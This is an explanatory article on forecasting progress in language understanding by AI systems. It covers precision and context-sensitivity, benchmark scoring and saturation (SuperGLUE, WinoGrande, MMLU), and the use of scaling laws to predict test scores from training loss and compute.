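# Forecasting progress in natural language understanding, its precision and its context-sensitivity

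## What language understanding, precision and context-sensitivity mean

Natural language understanding is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with extracting meaning from the text and speech people produce for one another. For decades researchers built a separate program for each job, such as sorting email or translating. A single large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text, can now do most of these jobs, including answering questions about contracts, summarising reports and following typed instructions. These models have improved fast, and the people who build, buy or regulate them want to know how well they will understand language in one year or in five. Forecasting progress in language understanding means trying to answer that question with numbers and dates.

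A forecast needs a definition of "understanding" that somebody can check. The usual definition is operational, meaning that a system understands a text to the extent that it can do what a competent reader could do with it. The OECD's *PISA 2018 Reading Framework*, the plan behind an international test of students near the end of compulsory schooling, describes what such a reader does. The reader finds the relevant passage, often by little more than matching words in the question to words on the page, and grasps the literal meaning of sentences. They then connect sentences into a whole, which takes inferences as small as working out what a pronoun refers to and as large as following an argument. Finally, a competent reader can evaluate a text, for instance by noticing that two sources contradict each other and deciding what to do about it. Examiners can test each of these skills with questions,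 and they can put the same questions to a machine.

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their behaviour to avoid what he considered a pointless dispute about whether they can think (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, 2012). The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a field still deeply divided over whether large language models "really" understand anything. It cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could do so in some non-trivial sense. A forecast of test results can be correct whether or not the models understand language.

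One difficulty with the operational definition is that forecasters measure only performance, which is how a person or model does on a particular occasion. Psychologists distinguish this from competence, the underlying capacity. A child can fail a test because she misread the question, and a model can fail because it put a correct answer in the wrong format. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into any single result, good or bad.

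### Precision

Precision means getting exactly what the words say. That covers negation, quantity, every stated condition, and scope, which is the stretch of a sentence that a word like "not" or "only" applies to. (People who build search engines use "precision" for the share of returned results that are relevant, which is a different matter.)

If a landlord writes "Not all of the tenants have paid", a reader who concludes that none have paid has misread the note, and may send reminders to people who owe nothing. The note rules out only that everybody has paid, so strictly speaking it would be true even if nobody had. Most readers assume that somebody has, because a landlord who knew of no payments would normally have written "none". So if someone asks whether any tenant has paid, the precise answer is "probably, but the note does not settle it".

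A model might be asked to "list the invoices that date from March, exceed €500 and still lack approval." If it drops the last condition, it will return all March invoices over €500, and a reader will notice the mistake only by checking the list against the instruction.

Small lapses of this kind add up quickly. If a model meets each condition 95% of the time and its lapses are independent, it will meet all three conditions about 86% of the time, and all ten conditions of a longer instruction only about 60% of the time. On ten-condition instructions, the same model would score about 95% on a test that gives partial credit for each condition but about 60% on one that requires all ten, so anyone forecasting progress in precision has to know how a test was scored.

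### Context-sensitivity

Context-sensitivity means correctly interpreting the same words in different ways depending on the surrounding text or situation. The simplest case is an ambiguous word. "The seal is in poor condition" means one thing on a plumber's job sheet and another in an aquarium's logbook.

Pronouns are harder. In the field's best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," any reader takes "it" to mean the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase, although the grammar is the same. A translator into French has to work out which is meant, because the French word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine. Levesque and colleagues call such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who gave this example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators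 a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" are the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" are the demonstrators.

The pairing makes the example useful because a program that always picks the noun closest to the pronoun, or always picks the grammatical subject, will give the same answer to both sentences. It will get exactly one of them wrong, which is no better than tossing a coin. Levesque and colleagues also excluded pairs in which a single word gives away the answer. In one such pair, women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or, in the other version, carcinogenic. Pills do not get pregnant, so a program could answer without reading the rest of the sentence. In a good pair, the reader has to use both the situation described in the sentence and outside knowledge, such as why a town council might refuse a permit. Context therefore includes what the reader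 knows about the world.

In linguistics, an implicature is a meaning that a speaker conveys without literally stating it. If someone asks "Shall we go through the budget now?" and a colleague replies "My train leaves in ten minutes," the reply means no. As an answer to "How are you getting home?", the same sentence would just be information.

The context that determines a word's meaning can also be far from it in the text. For example, page 2 of a lease might define "month" as 28 days, and page 90 might require three months' notice. A tenant who saw only page 90 would have no reason to suspect an unusual definition and would count three calendar months, about a week more than the 84 days required. To interpret the clause correctly, a model needs both pages in its context window, the most text it can take in at once. It must also apply the definition when it reaches the clause, which a large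 window doesn't guarantee.

Ordinary messages often demand both precision and context-sensitivity. An email late in a long thread might say, "Don't send them all of it unless she agrees." Reading it precisely means recognizing that it forbids sending the whole thing without her agreement but leaves open whether sending part of it is fine. Working out who "they" are, what "it" is and which woman in the thread has to agree depends on the earlier messages. A model could identify all three and still take the sentence to forbid sending anything, or it could interpret the prohibition correctly but ask the wrong woman for her agreement.

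### How a language model learns to read

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are random at first. In pretraining, the main stage of training, the developer's software runs through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) taken largely from the internet. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. People don't have to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

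Training loss measures how badly the model is doing at this. In its standard form it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $P$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given the ones before it. If the model were always certain and always right, every $P$ would be 1 and the loss would be zero. If it gave the right token a probability of one half every time, the loss would be about 0.69, and at one quarter about 1.39. Lower is better. Researchers often report the same information as perplexity, $e^{L}$, which in these two cases comes to 2 and 4: the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two, or four, equally likely tokens. Van Duijn and colleagues point out a trap for anyone comparing models. Developers cut text into tokens in different ways, so the losses of two models may not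 be on the same scale, and researchers sometimes convert them to bits per byte of text instead.

Predicting the next token can depend on understanding the text. For example, a story might read, "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too small, so she went out and bought a bigger..." A model that has worked out what "it" refers to will give "suitcase" a high probability. One that hasn't will spread probability across more words, and its loss on that token will be higher. But most other tokens in a long text depend on spelling, grammar and common phrases, and the loss averages over all of them. It can fall a good deal while the model's handling of pronouns, or of "not all", barely changes. Forecasters who start from training loss therefore also need to predict how it relates to a downstream score, meaning the model's result on a particular task.

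Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers). It grows with the number of weights and the amount of training text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute appeals to forecasters because developers have to plan and pay for it in advance, which makes it one of the few things about a future model that anyone can estimate before the model exists.

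Post-training is the training a model receives after pretraining. A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, which is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its better answers, as judged by people's preferences or an automatic check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs. Methods that predict reading ability from pretraining alone therefore leave out a growing source of improvement.

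### What makes a statement a forecast

A forecast includes a quantity, a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether it was right. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that by 31 December 2027 at least one publicly available model will correctly answer 90% or more of the questions in a certain lease-reading test, according to the results table that the test's maintainers publish. "AI will soon understand contracts" is not a forecast, because no event could show it to be wrong.

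The settling rule tends to need the most work. If it is incomplete, two people can agree about what happened and still disagree about who won the bet. The rule needs to specify whether the model may use a search tool, whether a question counts as solved if any one of ten attempts is right or only if the first is, and what happens if the maintainers find errors in their answer key and change it.

The probability matters because it lets us judge a forecaster over many forecasts. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, so one miss is weak evidence against the forecaster. But of a hundred forecasts made at 70%, about seventy should come true. The match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration. A forecaster may also give a range, such as 80% confidence that the best score at the end of 2027 will lie between 82% and 94%.

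Forecasts also differ in what they are about, which causes much confusion. The easiest thing to forecast, and to settle, is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. But a system can reach a high score without the ability that people expected to come with it. Systems passed 90% on Winograd-style sentences in 2019, but Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that this did not amount to commonsense reasoning. Two of them had helped to propose the test, so they had little reason to play down the success. Someone who had correctly predicted the score in 2015 could still have been badly wrong about what machines would be able to do.

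A forecast of an ability addresses what people want to know, but it is harder to settle. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, for example, rates language ability on a five-level scale, from problems that machines solved long ago to everything a human can do with language. A system earns a level if it shows most of the listed abilities consistently and reliably. The OECD's experts placed the models of November 2024 on the border between levels 2 and 3, citing weak analytical reasoning and a tendency to invent facts, and gave them a 3. Another panel might have given them a 2, and a forecast of "level 4 by 2028" would be open to the same kind of disagreement.

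Test scores are an even weaker guide to usefulness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which results on tests before release often seem to overstate how much a system helps in practice, because the tests leave out much of what makes real tasks difficult. Whether a law firm lets a model check leases without a lawyer rereading them depends partly on how well the model reads, but also on its price, who is liable for a mistake, and how expensive a rare bad mistake would be. A forecast that a score will reach 95% does not cover these other factors.

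Some forecasters fit a formula that predicts training loss from training compute, then use the loss to predict a test score. Others use patterns in many existing models' results across many tests to predict how a new model will do. A third approach extends a trend over time, in a single score or an index that combines many, without modelling its causes. Forecasts can also rely on judgement, with experts, practised forecasters or AI models estimating a probability from whatever evidence they have.

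## How benchmarks score understanding and when the scores stop separating models

All of these methods predict a score, which depends on many small decisions by the people who built the test. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a collection of eight English tasks that was a leading test of language understanding for a few years.

### From one question to a score

BoolQ, one of the eight tasks, pairs yes/no questions that anonymous users typed into Google with paragraphs from Wikipedia. One of the questions is "is barq's root beer a pepsi product". Its paragraph describes a soft drink that the Barq family owns and the Coca-Cola Company bottles. The paragraph doesn't mention Pepsi, so the reader has to make a small inference. The answer key lists "no", which makes "no" correct by definition when a model is scored.

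A model's accuracy is the share of the 3,245 test questions on which its answer matches the key. A program that always gave the more common answer would score 62.3%, so the useful part of the scale starts there. Wang and colleagues kept the test answers private and limited each user to six submissions a month, to make it harder for developers to tune their systems to the test.

The questions are only a sample, and another 3,245 of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For an accuracy $s$ on $n$ questions it is

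$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is about half a percentage point on a test of 3,245 questions and 3 points on a test of 100. Small tests are especially bad at measuring progress near a perfect score. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, but it takes more than a thousand questions to distinguish that improvement from luck.

Other tasks need more complicated scoring. In MultiRC, each question comes with several candidate answers, any number of which may be true. People scored 81.8 when judged candidate by candidate on F1, a measure that penalises both accepting false answers and missing true ones, but they got every candidate right on only 51.9% of the questions. Wang and colleagues average these two figures into one task score, then average the eight task scores with equal weight because they had no fair way to choose weights. People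 score 89.8 overall. The pronoun task has 146 test items and the news-reading task about 10,000, so a mistake about one pronoun lowers a model's overall score roughly seventy times as much as a mistake about one news story.

### What "human level" measures

Wang and colleagues measured human performance on BoolQ by hiring crowd workers online, giving them a short training round, and having five of them answer each of 100 test questions. The majority answer matched the key 89% of the time. With only 100 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. The five systems at the top of the SuperGLUE table in 2023 scored between 90.5% and 92.4% on BoolQ, above the human figure but well within its margin of error.

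In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found similar problems across the collection. On almost every task, people answered only a small subset of the questions given to the systems. Most human scores came from majority votes, which reduce the effect of individual mistakes, but the score for judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences was an average of individual scores. On the news-reading task, the workers earned about $3.60 an hour, which may be one reason systems beat them there.

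The answer keys also contain mistakes. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "true" as the answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel". In a MultiRC item, "mass of the object" is marked correct and "the object's mass" incorrect. Other items are vague. According to the key, "In most Pacific countries there are very few women in parliament" implies "Women are poorly represented in parliament". A strict reader could reject this implication because the second sentence drops the restriction to most Pacific countries, and would be marked wrong.

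A model has an advantage on such items because it can train on thousands of examples labelled in the same way and learn the labellers' habits, whereas the crowd workers saw about 30. Suppose that one item in five is vague enough to split competent readers evenly. A person who makes no mistakes on the clear items will then score 90%. A model that gets one clear item in twenty wrong, but has learned which answer the labellers favour on the vague ones, will score 96%, six points above the human baseline, even though it reads less accurately than the person.

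"Human level" on SuperGLUE therefore means matching an answer key about as often as briefly trained crowd workers did. A model equivalent to a human reader would also have to respond to whatever leads people to prefer one interpretation over another, but an ordinary accuracy score treats disagreements between readers as noise. Declerck and colleagues add that this doesn't prove people are still better, because nobody had run a fair comparison.

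### From Winograd sentences to MMLU

Models took longest to do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge. Ernest Davis wrote most of its sentence pairs in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour, and researchers usually report results on just 273 sentences. At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than guessing. Two years later, systems built on BERT, then a leading language model, still made no progress on a version of the task. Extrapolating from the results up to 2018 would have led a forecaster to predict no improvement, but Kocijan and colleagues recount that the best score then reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

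GLUE, the forerunner of SuperGLUE, combined nine tasks and appeared in 2018. The best average score was 70.0 at launch and had risen to 83.9 by 24 May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, put human performance at 87.1. Their annotators were non-experts who had seen brief instructions and 20 examples of each task. By early July a model had passed the human score with 88.4. But models were still far behind people at exact reading, which GLUE tested with sentence pairs that experts had written to probe particular features of language, such as double negation and "or". Wang and colleagues report that the best result on these pairs was 0.42, against 0.80 for people, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfection 1. On some features models did no better than chance.

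SuperGLUE was designed to be harder than GLUE and kept its two most difficult tasks. The best model initially scored 71.5, against 89.8 for humans, and the benchmark's makers wrote that they expected the gaps to be challenging to close. Less than two years later, a model called DeBERTa had matched human performance, as Vania, Htut and colleagues noted in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021). By 2023, according to Declerck and colleagues, the human entry ranked eighth on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE. The top score on the pronoun task, where the best program in 2019 had been 35 points behind people, was now 98.6%. Older tests had lasted much longer. According to *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, a 2021 overview, it took more than 15 years for models to reach superhuman scores on classic tests of handwritten digits and telephone speech.

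WinoGrande, from 2019, was an attempt to make Winograd-style sentences in bulk without giving away the answers. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes the procedure. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 items, each starting from a randomly chosen how-to article to avoid repetition, and other workers checked that the sentences were unambiguous to people. The researchers then trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and removed items that more than 75% of them got right, on the theory that such simple programs could succeed only by exploiting surface patterns. After several rounds, 12,282 items remained.

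*WinoWhat* (2025), a study that rephrased WinoGrande's sentences, gives the original scores as 94% for people and 79.1% for the best model. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, still below the human score four years after WinoGrande's release. Developers were still reporting WinoGrande scores for new models in 2024, and one capability index uses the benchmark as its zero point.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Despite its name, it tests knowledge at least as much as reading. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the exam, gives a human score of 34.5% for crowd workers and about 89.8% for experts. The expert figure is based on top candidates' marks in real exams where these were known and on an educated guess elsewhere. A forecast that models will "reach human level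 on MMLU" could be off by years depending on which figure the forecaster had in mind.

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022 (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022), already above an expert forecast for mid-2023. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review of eight years of scores, lists 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. It puts the useful life of GLUE at about two years and that of MMLU at roughly four. Some sites that collect benchmark results now mark MMLU as saturated and leave it out of their rankings. MMLU remains valuable as a historical record, since one standardised leaderboard covers 79 models, according to *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers claim record scores.

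Researchers responded with harder exams, such as MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and increasingly with tasks that require a model to act. Kaliaperumal found that developers presented their mid-2026 flagship models mainly through long tasks such as repairing software. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known of these tests, was already 97%. This shift makes language understanding harder to forecast, because the newest models have fewer published results on reading tests.

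### Measuring saturation

Beating the human figure doesn't by itself make a test useless, because models above it may still differ. Vania and colleagues examined 29 English tests to see which could still tell good models apart. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability $\theta$ together with the properties of each question:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta)}}$$

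Here $\beta$ is the question's difficulty, $\alpha$ is how sharply it separates weaker from stronger models, and $\gamma$ is the chance of getting it right by luck. The curve is steepest near $\theta=\beta$, so a question is most informative about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. Once the best model's ability is far above $\beta$, the curve is nearly flat, and further progress barely changes the probability of a correct answer.

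By this measure, several tests of whether one sentence follows from another had little room left for progress in 2021, while some tests of reading and common sense still had some. The gap between human and machine scores was a poor guide to how much room was left, with a correlation of only 0.21 across 22 tests.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, needed a measure that they could calculate from published leaderboards alone. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that anyone seems able to reach. Their saturation index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$. First they shrink the number of test items $n$ to an "effective" size, and use it to estimate the standard error of the gap:

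$$n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Then they divide the gap by this error and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_{\Delta}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation and values of 0.9 or more as very high.

Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 10,000-item test and the fifth best scores 90%. The effective size is 100, and the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.000736 + 0.0009}$, or about 0.040. The gap of 0.02 is therefore about half a standard error, and the index is $e^{-0.24}$, or about 0.78, which means the benchmark is highly saturated.

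With all 10,000 items in the formula, the standard error is only 0.004. The same gap is then almost five standard errors wide and the index is nearly zero, which puts the benchmark in the lowest category. The benchmark's category therefore depends on the exponent. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their tests ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest to dominate. But larger tests are better at separating models, and the ordinary standard error is the right one for judging whether a two-point gap could be due to chance in the choice of items. One could defend the square root as a rough allowance for noise that doesn't shrink as a test grows, such as the effect of prompt wording.

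When Akhtar and colleagues raised the exponent from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of their 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore more reliable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated than for counting how many are saturated.

The formula also uses the best score so far in place of the highest possible score, so five models all stuck at 30% would produce a high index too. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and concede that it is often hard to tell from saturation.

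With those reservations, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or higher, and 14 of these were at 0.9 or higher. When Akhtar and colleagues considered many properties together, a benchmark's age and test set size were the most consistent predictors. Age alone had a weak effect. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because the formula includes $n$, so a larger test always gets a lower index for the same scores.

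Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The comparison between multiple-choice and free-form tests is more reliable because there were about 30 of each, and it showed no meaningful difference either. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to keep separating models better than others of similar age.

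### What saturation does to a forecast

Linear extrapolation fails most obviously as scores approach 100%. A line through the MMLU scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 crosses 100% in early 2024 and predicts about 113% for December of that year, when o1 scored 91.8%. A forecaster can instead fit a logistic curve, which levels off, but then has to choose the score at which it does so. If one answer in twelve in the key were wrong, even a perfect reader would score only about 92%, and o1 would already be at the ceiling. With a flawless key, o1 would still be getting one question in twelve wrong. These two possibilities imply very different forecasts, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine which is closer to the truth.

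Saturation can also look like a slowdown in progress. MMLU scores rose by 42.5 points in the three years before GPT-4 but by only 5.4 points in the 21 months after it, even though models improved a great deal on harder tests during those 21 months.

Flat scores early in a test's life can be just as misleading. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,079 score histories from language and vision tests by shape. Of these, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed flat for a while and then shot up, as the Winograd scores did. Scores sometimes levelled off because researchers had lost interest in a test, not because it had reached its ceiling.

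Forecasts can also fail when people lose interest in a benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues found that many leaderboards are not updated regularly and omit new models, so a forecast about the best score in a published table may fail because nobody entered the result. Even with an up-to-date table, the answer to a question such as "which company's model will lead in December?" depends largely on chance when the top five models are within each other's margin of error.

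### Getting more out of a saturated test

The usual remedy is a harder test, but that takes time to write and check, and the new scores don't continue the old series. An alternative is to look at how models arrive at their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in October 2026, tried this with past models. It splits model releases into half-years and counts a question as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year all got it right. The study then tried to predict how well newer models would do on the remaining, harder questions, using only transcripts in which those models had answered saturated questions correctly.

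The best method had a language model compare two transcripts at a time and judge which came from the more capable model. Across 16 new models, its average squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that used scores alone. The baseline was easy to beat because every new model had a perfect score on the saturated questions by design. It assigned each one the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which amounts to assuming no progress. Continuing the earlier trend might have closed part of the gap in error.

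The gains were statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics, and the study included no tests of language understanding. It is doubtful that the method would work for short reading questions, where a correct answer may be a single word. The transcripts would have to include the model's reasoning, since hiding it made the predictions three to four times worse in three of the four subjects.

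The method's worst failure came in early 2025, with the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Judging from transcripts, it underestimated the mathematical ability of all these models, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for conventional models of the same period. Deleting the reasoning from the transcripts only roughly halved the error. The comparisons had been calibrated on models that worked differently, so the method failed just as ability rose sharply.

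## Predicting scores from training loss and compute

Developers set a model's training compute in advance, so forecasters can use it to predict test scores before the model has produced any transcripts. The usual method has two steps. A scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller models, predicts training loss from compute. A second curve, fitted to existing models' results, then predicts the downstream score from that loss.

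### The two formulas

For the loss, most researchers use a formula that the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, made popular in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{W^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $W$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $E$ is a floor that no model can get below, because nobody can always guess the next word. Researchers estimate the constants by training many models of different sizes. Training takes about $6WD$ operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade a bigger model against more text. At the best balance, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks as a power of the compute $C$, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Small-Scale Experiments*:

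$$L - E \propto C^{-\frac{ab}{a+b}}$$

The Chinchilla paper put $E$ at 1.69, $a$ at 0.34 and $b$ at 0.28. The exponent is then about 0.15, so a hundred times more compute halves the gap between the loss and $E$. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and about 1.81 for a model with a hundred times the compute.

The second curve converts such a loss into a score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a common form:

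$$s = h + k\,e^{cx}$$

where $s$ is the score, $x$ measures how badly the model predicts a "validation" text that it didn't train on, and $h$, $k$ and $c$ are fitted separately for each task. This curve flattens out at one end only, so it can't both start at the guessing level and level off near a ceiling. A logistic curve can:

$$s = g + \frac{m-g}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here $g$ is the score from guessing, $m$ is the ceiling, $L_0$ is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between them, and $k$ sets the steepness.

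Suppose $g$ is 25%, $m$ is 95%, $L_0$ is 1.9 and $k$ is 20. A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 lifts the score from 47% to 85%. If the scaling law is slightly off and the loss comes out at 1.83, the score will be 81%. On the steep part of the curve, an error of 0.02 in the loss shifts the score by four points, and that excludes any error in the curve itself.

### "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"

In 2020, Lukas Finnveden tried this on language tasks in the blog post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. OpenAI had published test results for eight sizes of GPT-3. Finnveden sorted the tests into 11 categories, including reading comprehension, Winograd-style pronoun questions and choosing the right ending for a passage. He rescaled the scores in each category so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best result that seemed possible, then plotted them against the logarithm of the loss.

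Scores in most categories rose at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters, and ANLI, a test whose writers looked for items that fooled a language model. One ANLI item defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, and asks whether the statement "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" is consistent with that definition. A careful reader will see that it isn't. Only the largest version of GPT-3 had begun to do better than guessing on such items.

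Finnveden fitted straight lines and S-curves, and used OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws to convert loss into compute. On these projections, near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times more compute, at a cost of about $1 billion in 2020 prices. Finnveden thought it more likely than not that models would reach such scores with 100,000 to a million times more compute, if developers kept scaling up the same design.

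The first check came in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden reported that the average across categories was right on the S-curve trend. Reading comprehension was also on trend, and SuperGLUE was above it. Scores for resolving Winograd-style pronouns, answering factual questions and completing passages were below it. An update in 2023 added GPT-4, for which only four of the tests had published results. The average was again on trend, with WinoGrande below it and school science questions above it.

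This record is good for an average but mediocre for single abilities. It also comes from a less demanding test than it seems. Google hadn't published PaLM's loss, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and the amount of training text, and errors in that estimate could have cancelled errors in predicting scores from loss. The average gave every category equal weight, which Finnveden called totally arbitrary. PaLM also benefited from two years of better training methods, so landing exactly on a trend fitted to GPT-3 could count as slightly disappointing.

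The compute projections held up less well. The Chinchilla paper, which appeared a few days before PaLM, showed that OpenAI's scaling laws had led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of training text. Developers could reach the same loss with less compute by training smaller models on more text, so Finnveden's milestones should arrive sooner than the original post projected.

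*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested such predictions more systematically. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, collected results for 36 models from 11 families whose compute spanned five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The benchmarks were MMLU and BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 language tasks. In back-tests, Epoch AI hid the results of the strongest models, fitted an S-curve to the rest and compared the curve's predictions with the hidden scores. Predictions of overall scores one order of magnitude of compute ahead were off by 6 percentage points on average.

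An error of that size is small enough for forecasts to be useful in the middle of the scale, but less so near the top. A forecast of 92% that could easily be 6 points off hardly distinguishes a model that still makes many mistakes from one that makes almost none. Errors also grew as the method extrapolated further. It did badly when the only data came from weak models, because the flat start of an S-curve gives little information about where the steep part begins. On single tasks, more than half of the predictions were within 10%, but a minority missed by far more. Predictions for multiple-choice tasks were among the worst.

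### Where predictability gets lost in a multiple-choice test

Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but multiple-choice scores are much harder to predict, which is odd because both are calculated from the same probabilities. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation of those scores step by step to identify where the connection to compute weakens.

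Scoring starts with the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer as a continuation of the question. With its sign flipped, this is the model's loss on the answer. Taking the exponential turns it back into an ordinary probability:

$$p(\text{right}) = e^{\log p(\text{right})}$$

The model also gives some probability to thousands of continuations that aren't among the options. The scoring program ignores these and calculates the right answer's share of the probability given to the options:

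$$\text{share} = \frac{p(\text{right})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

Finally, to calculate accuracy, the program marks the item correct if the right answer has a larger share than any other option, and incorrect if not.

Take a question with two options: what is too big in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big"? Suppose a small and a larger model give these probabilities:

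| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "the trophy" (right) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of "the suitcase" (wrong) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Share of the right answer | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Marked | correct | incorrect |

The larger model gives the right answer a higher probability, so its loss on that answer is lower. It has perhaps learned that the answer to a question like this is one of the objects in the sentence, which makes both options more likely. But the probability of the wrong option rose more, so the larger model gets the item wrong where the smaller model got it right.

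Schaeffer and colleagues measured how often this happens, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks, including WinoGrande and MMLU. For every test item, they calculated the correlation between each quantity and compute across the models of a family, where 1 means perfect agreement. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the items had a correlation above 0.75 when the quantity was the log-likelihood of the right answer. Converting the log-likelihood to a probability didn't change the correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. When the calculation also included the wrong options, only about 40% of the items were above 0.75. Marking items as correct or incorrect lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

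Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these upsets don't cancel out over thousands of items, because the effect of a shift in probability depends on which wrong options are nearly as probable as the right one. A model that gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4 is correct if it spreads the rest evenly, but incorrect if it puts 0.5 on one wrong option. Epoch AI's 6-point error shows that the total score can still be fairly predictable, at least for a broad collection of tests. The argument applies more strongly to a single test, and probably most strongly to tests of exact reading, whose wrong options tend to differ from the right one by a "not" or an "all". A model that captures the topic but not the wording will give both substantial probability.

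Forecasters could in principle also extrapolate the probability of every wrong option on every item. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong options usually gain probability together, which is encouraging. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The models in the study had at most 13 billion weights, and nobody knows whether such item-by-item trends would hold for much larger models.

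### Sudden abilities

Scores are hardest to extrapolate when they stay at the level of guessing across successive models and then rise sharply. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. By that definition, no one could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

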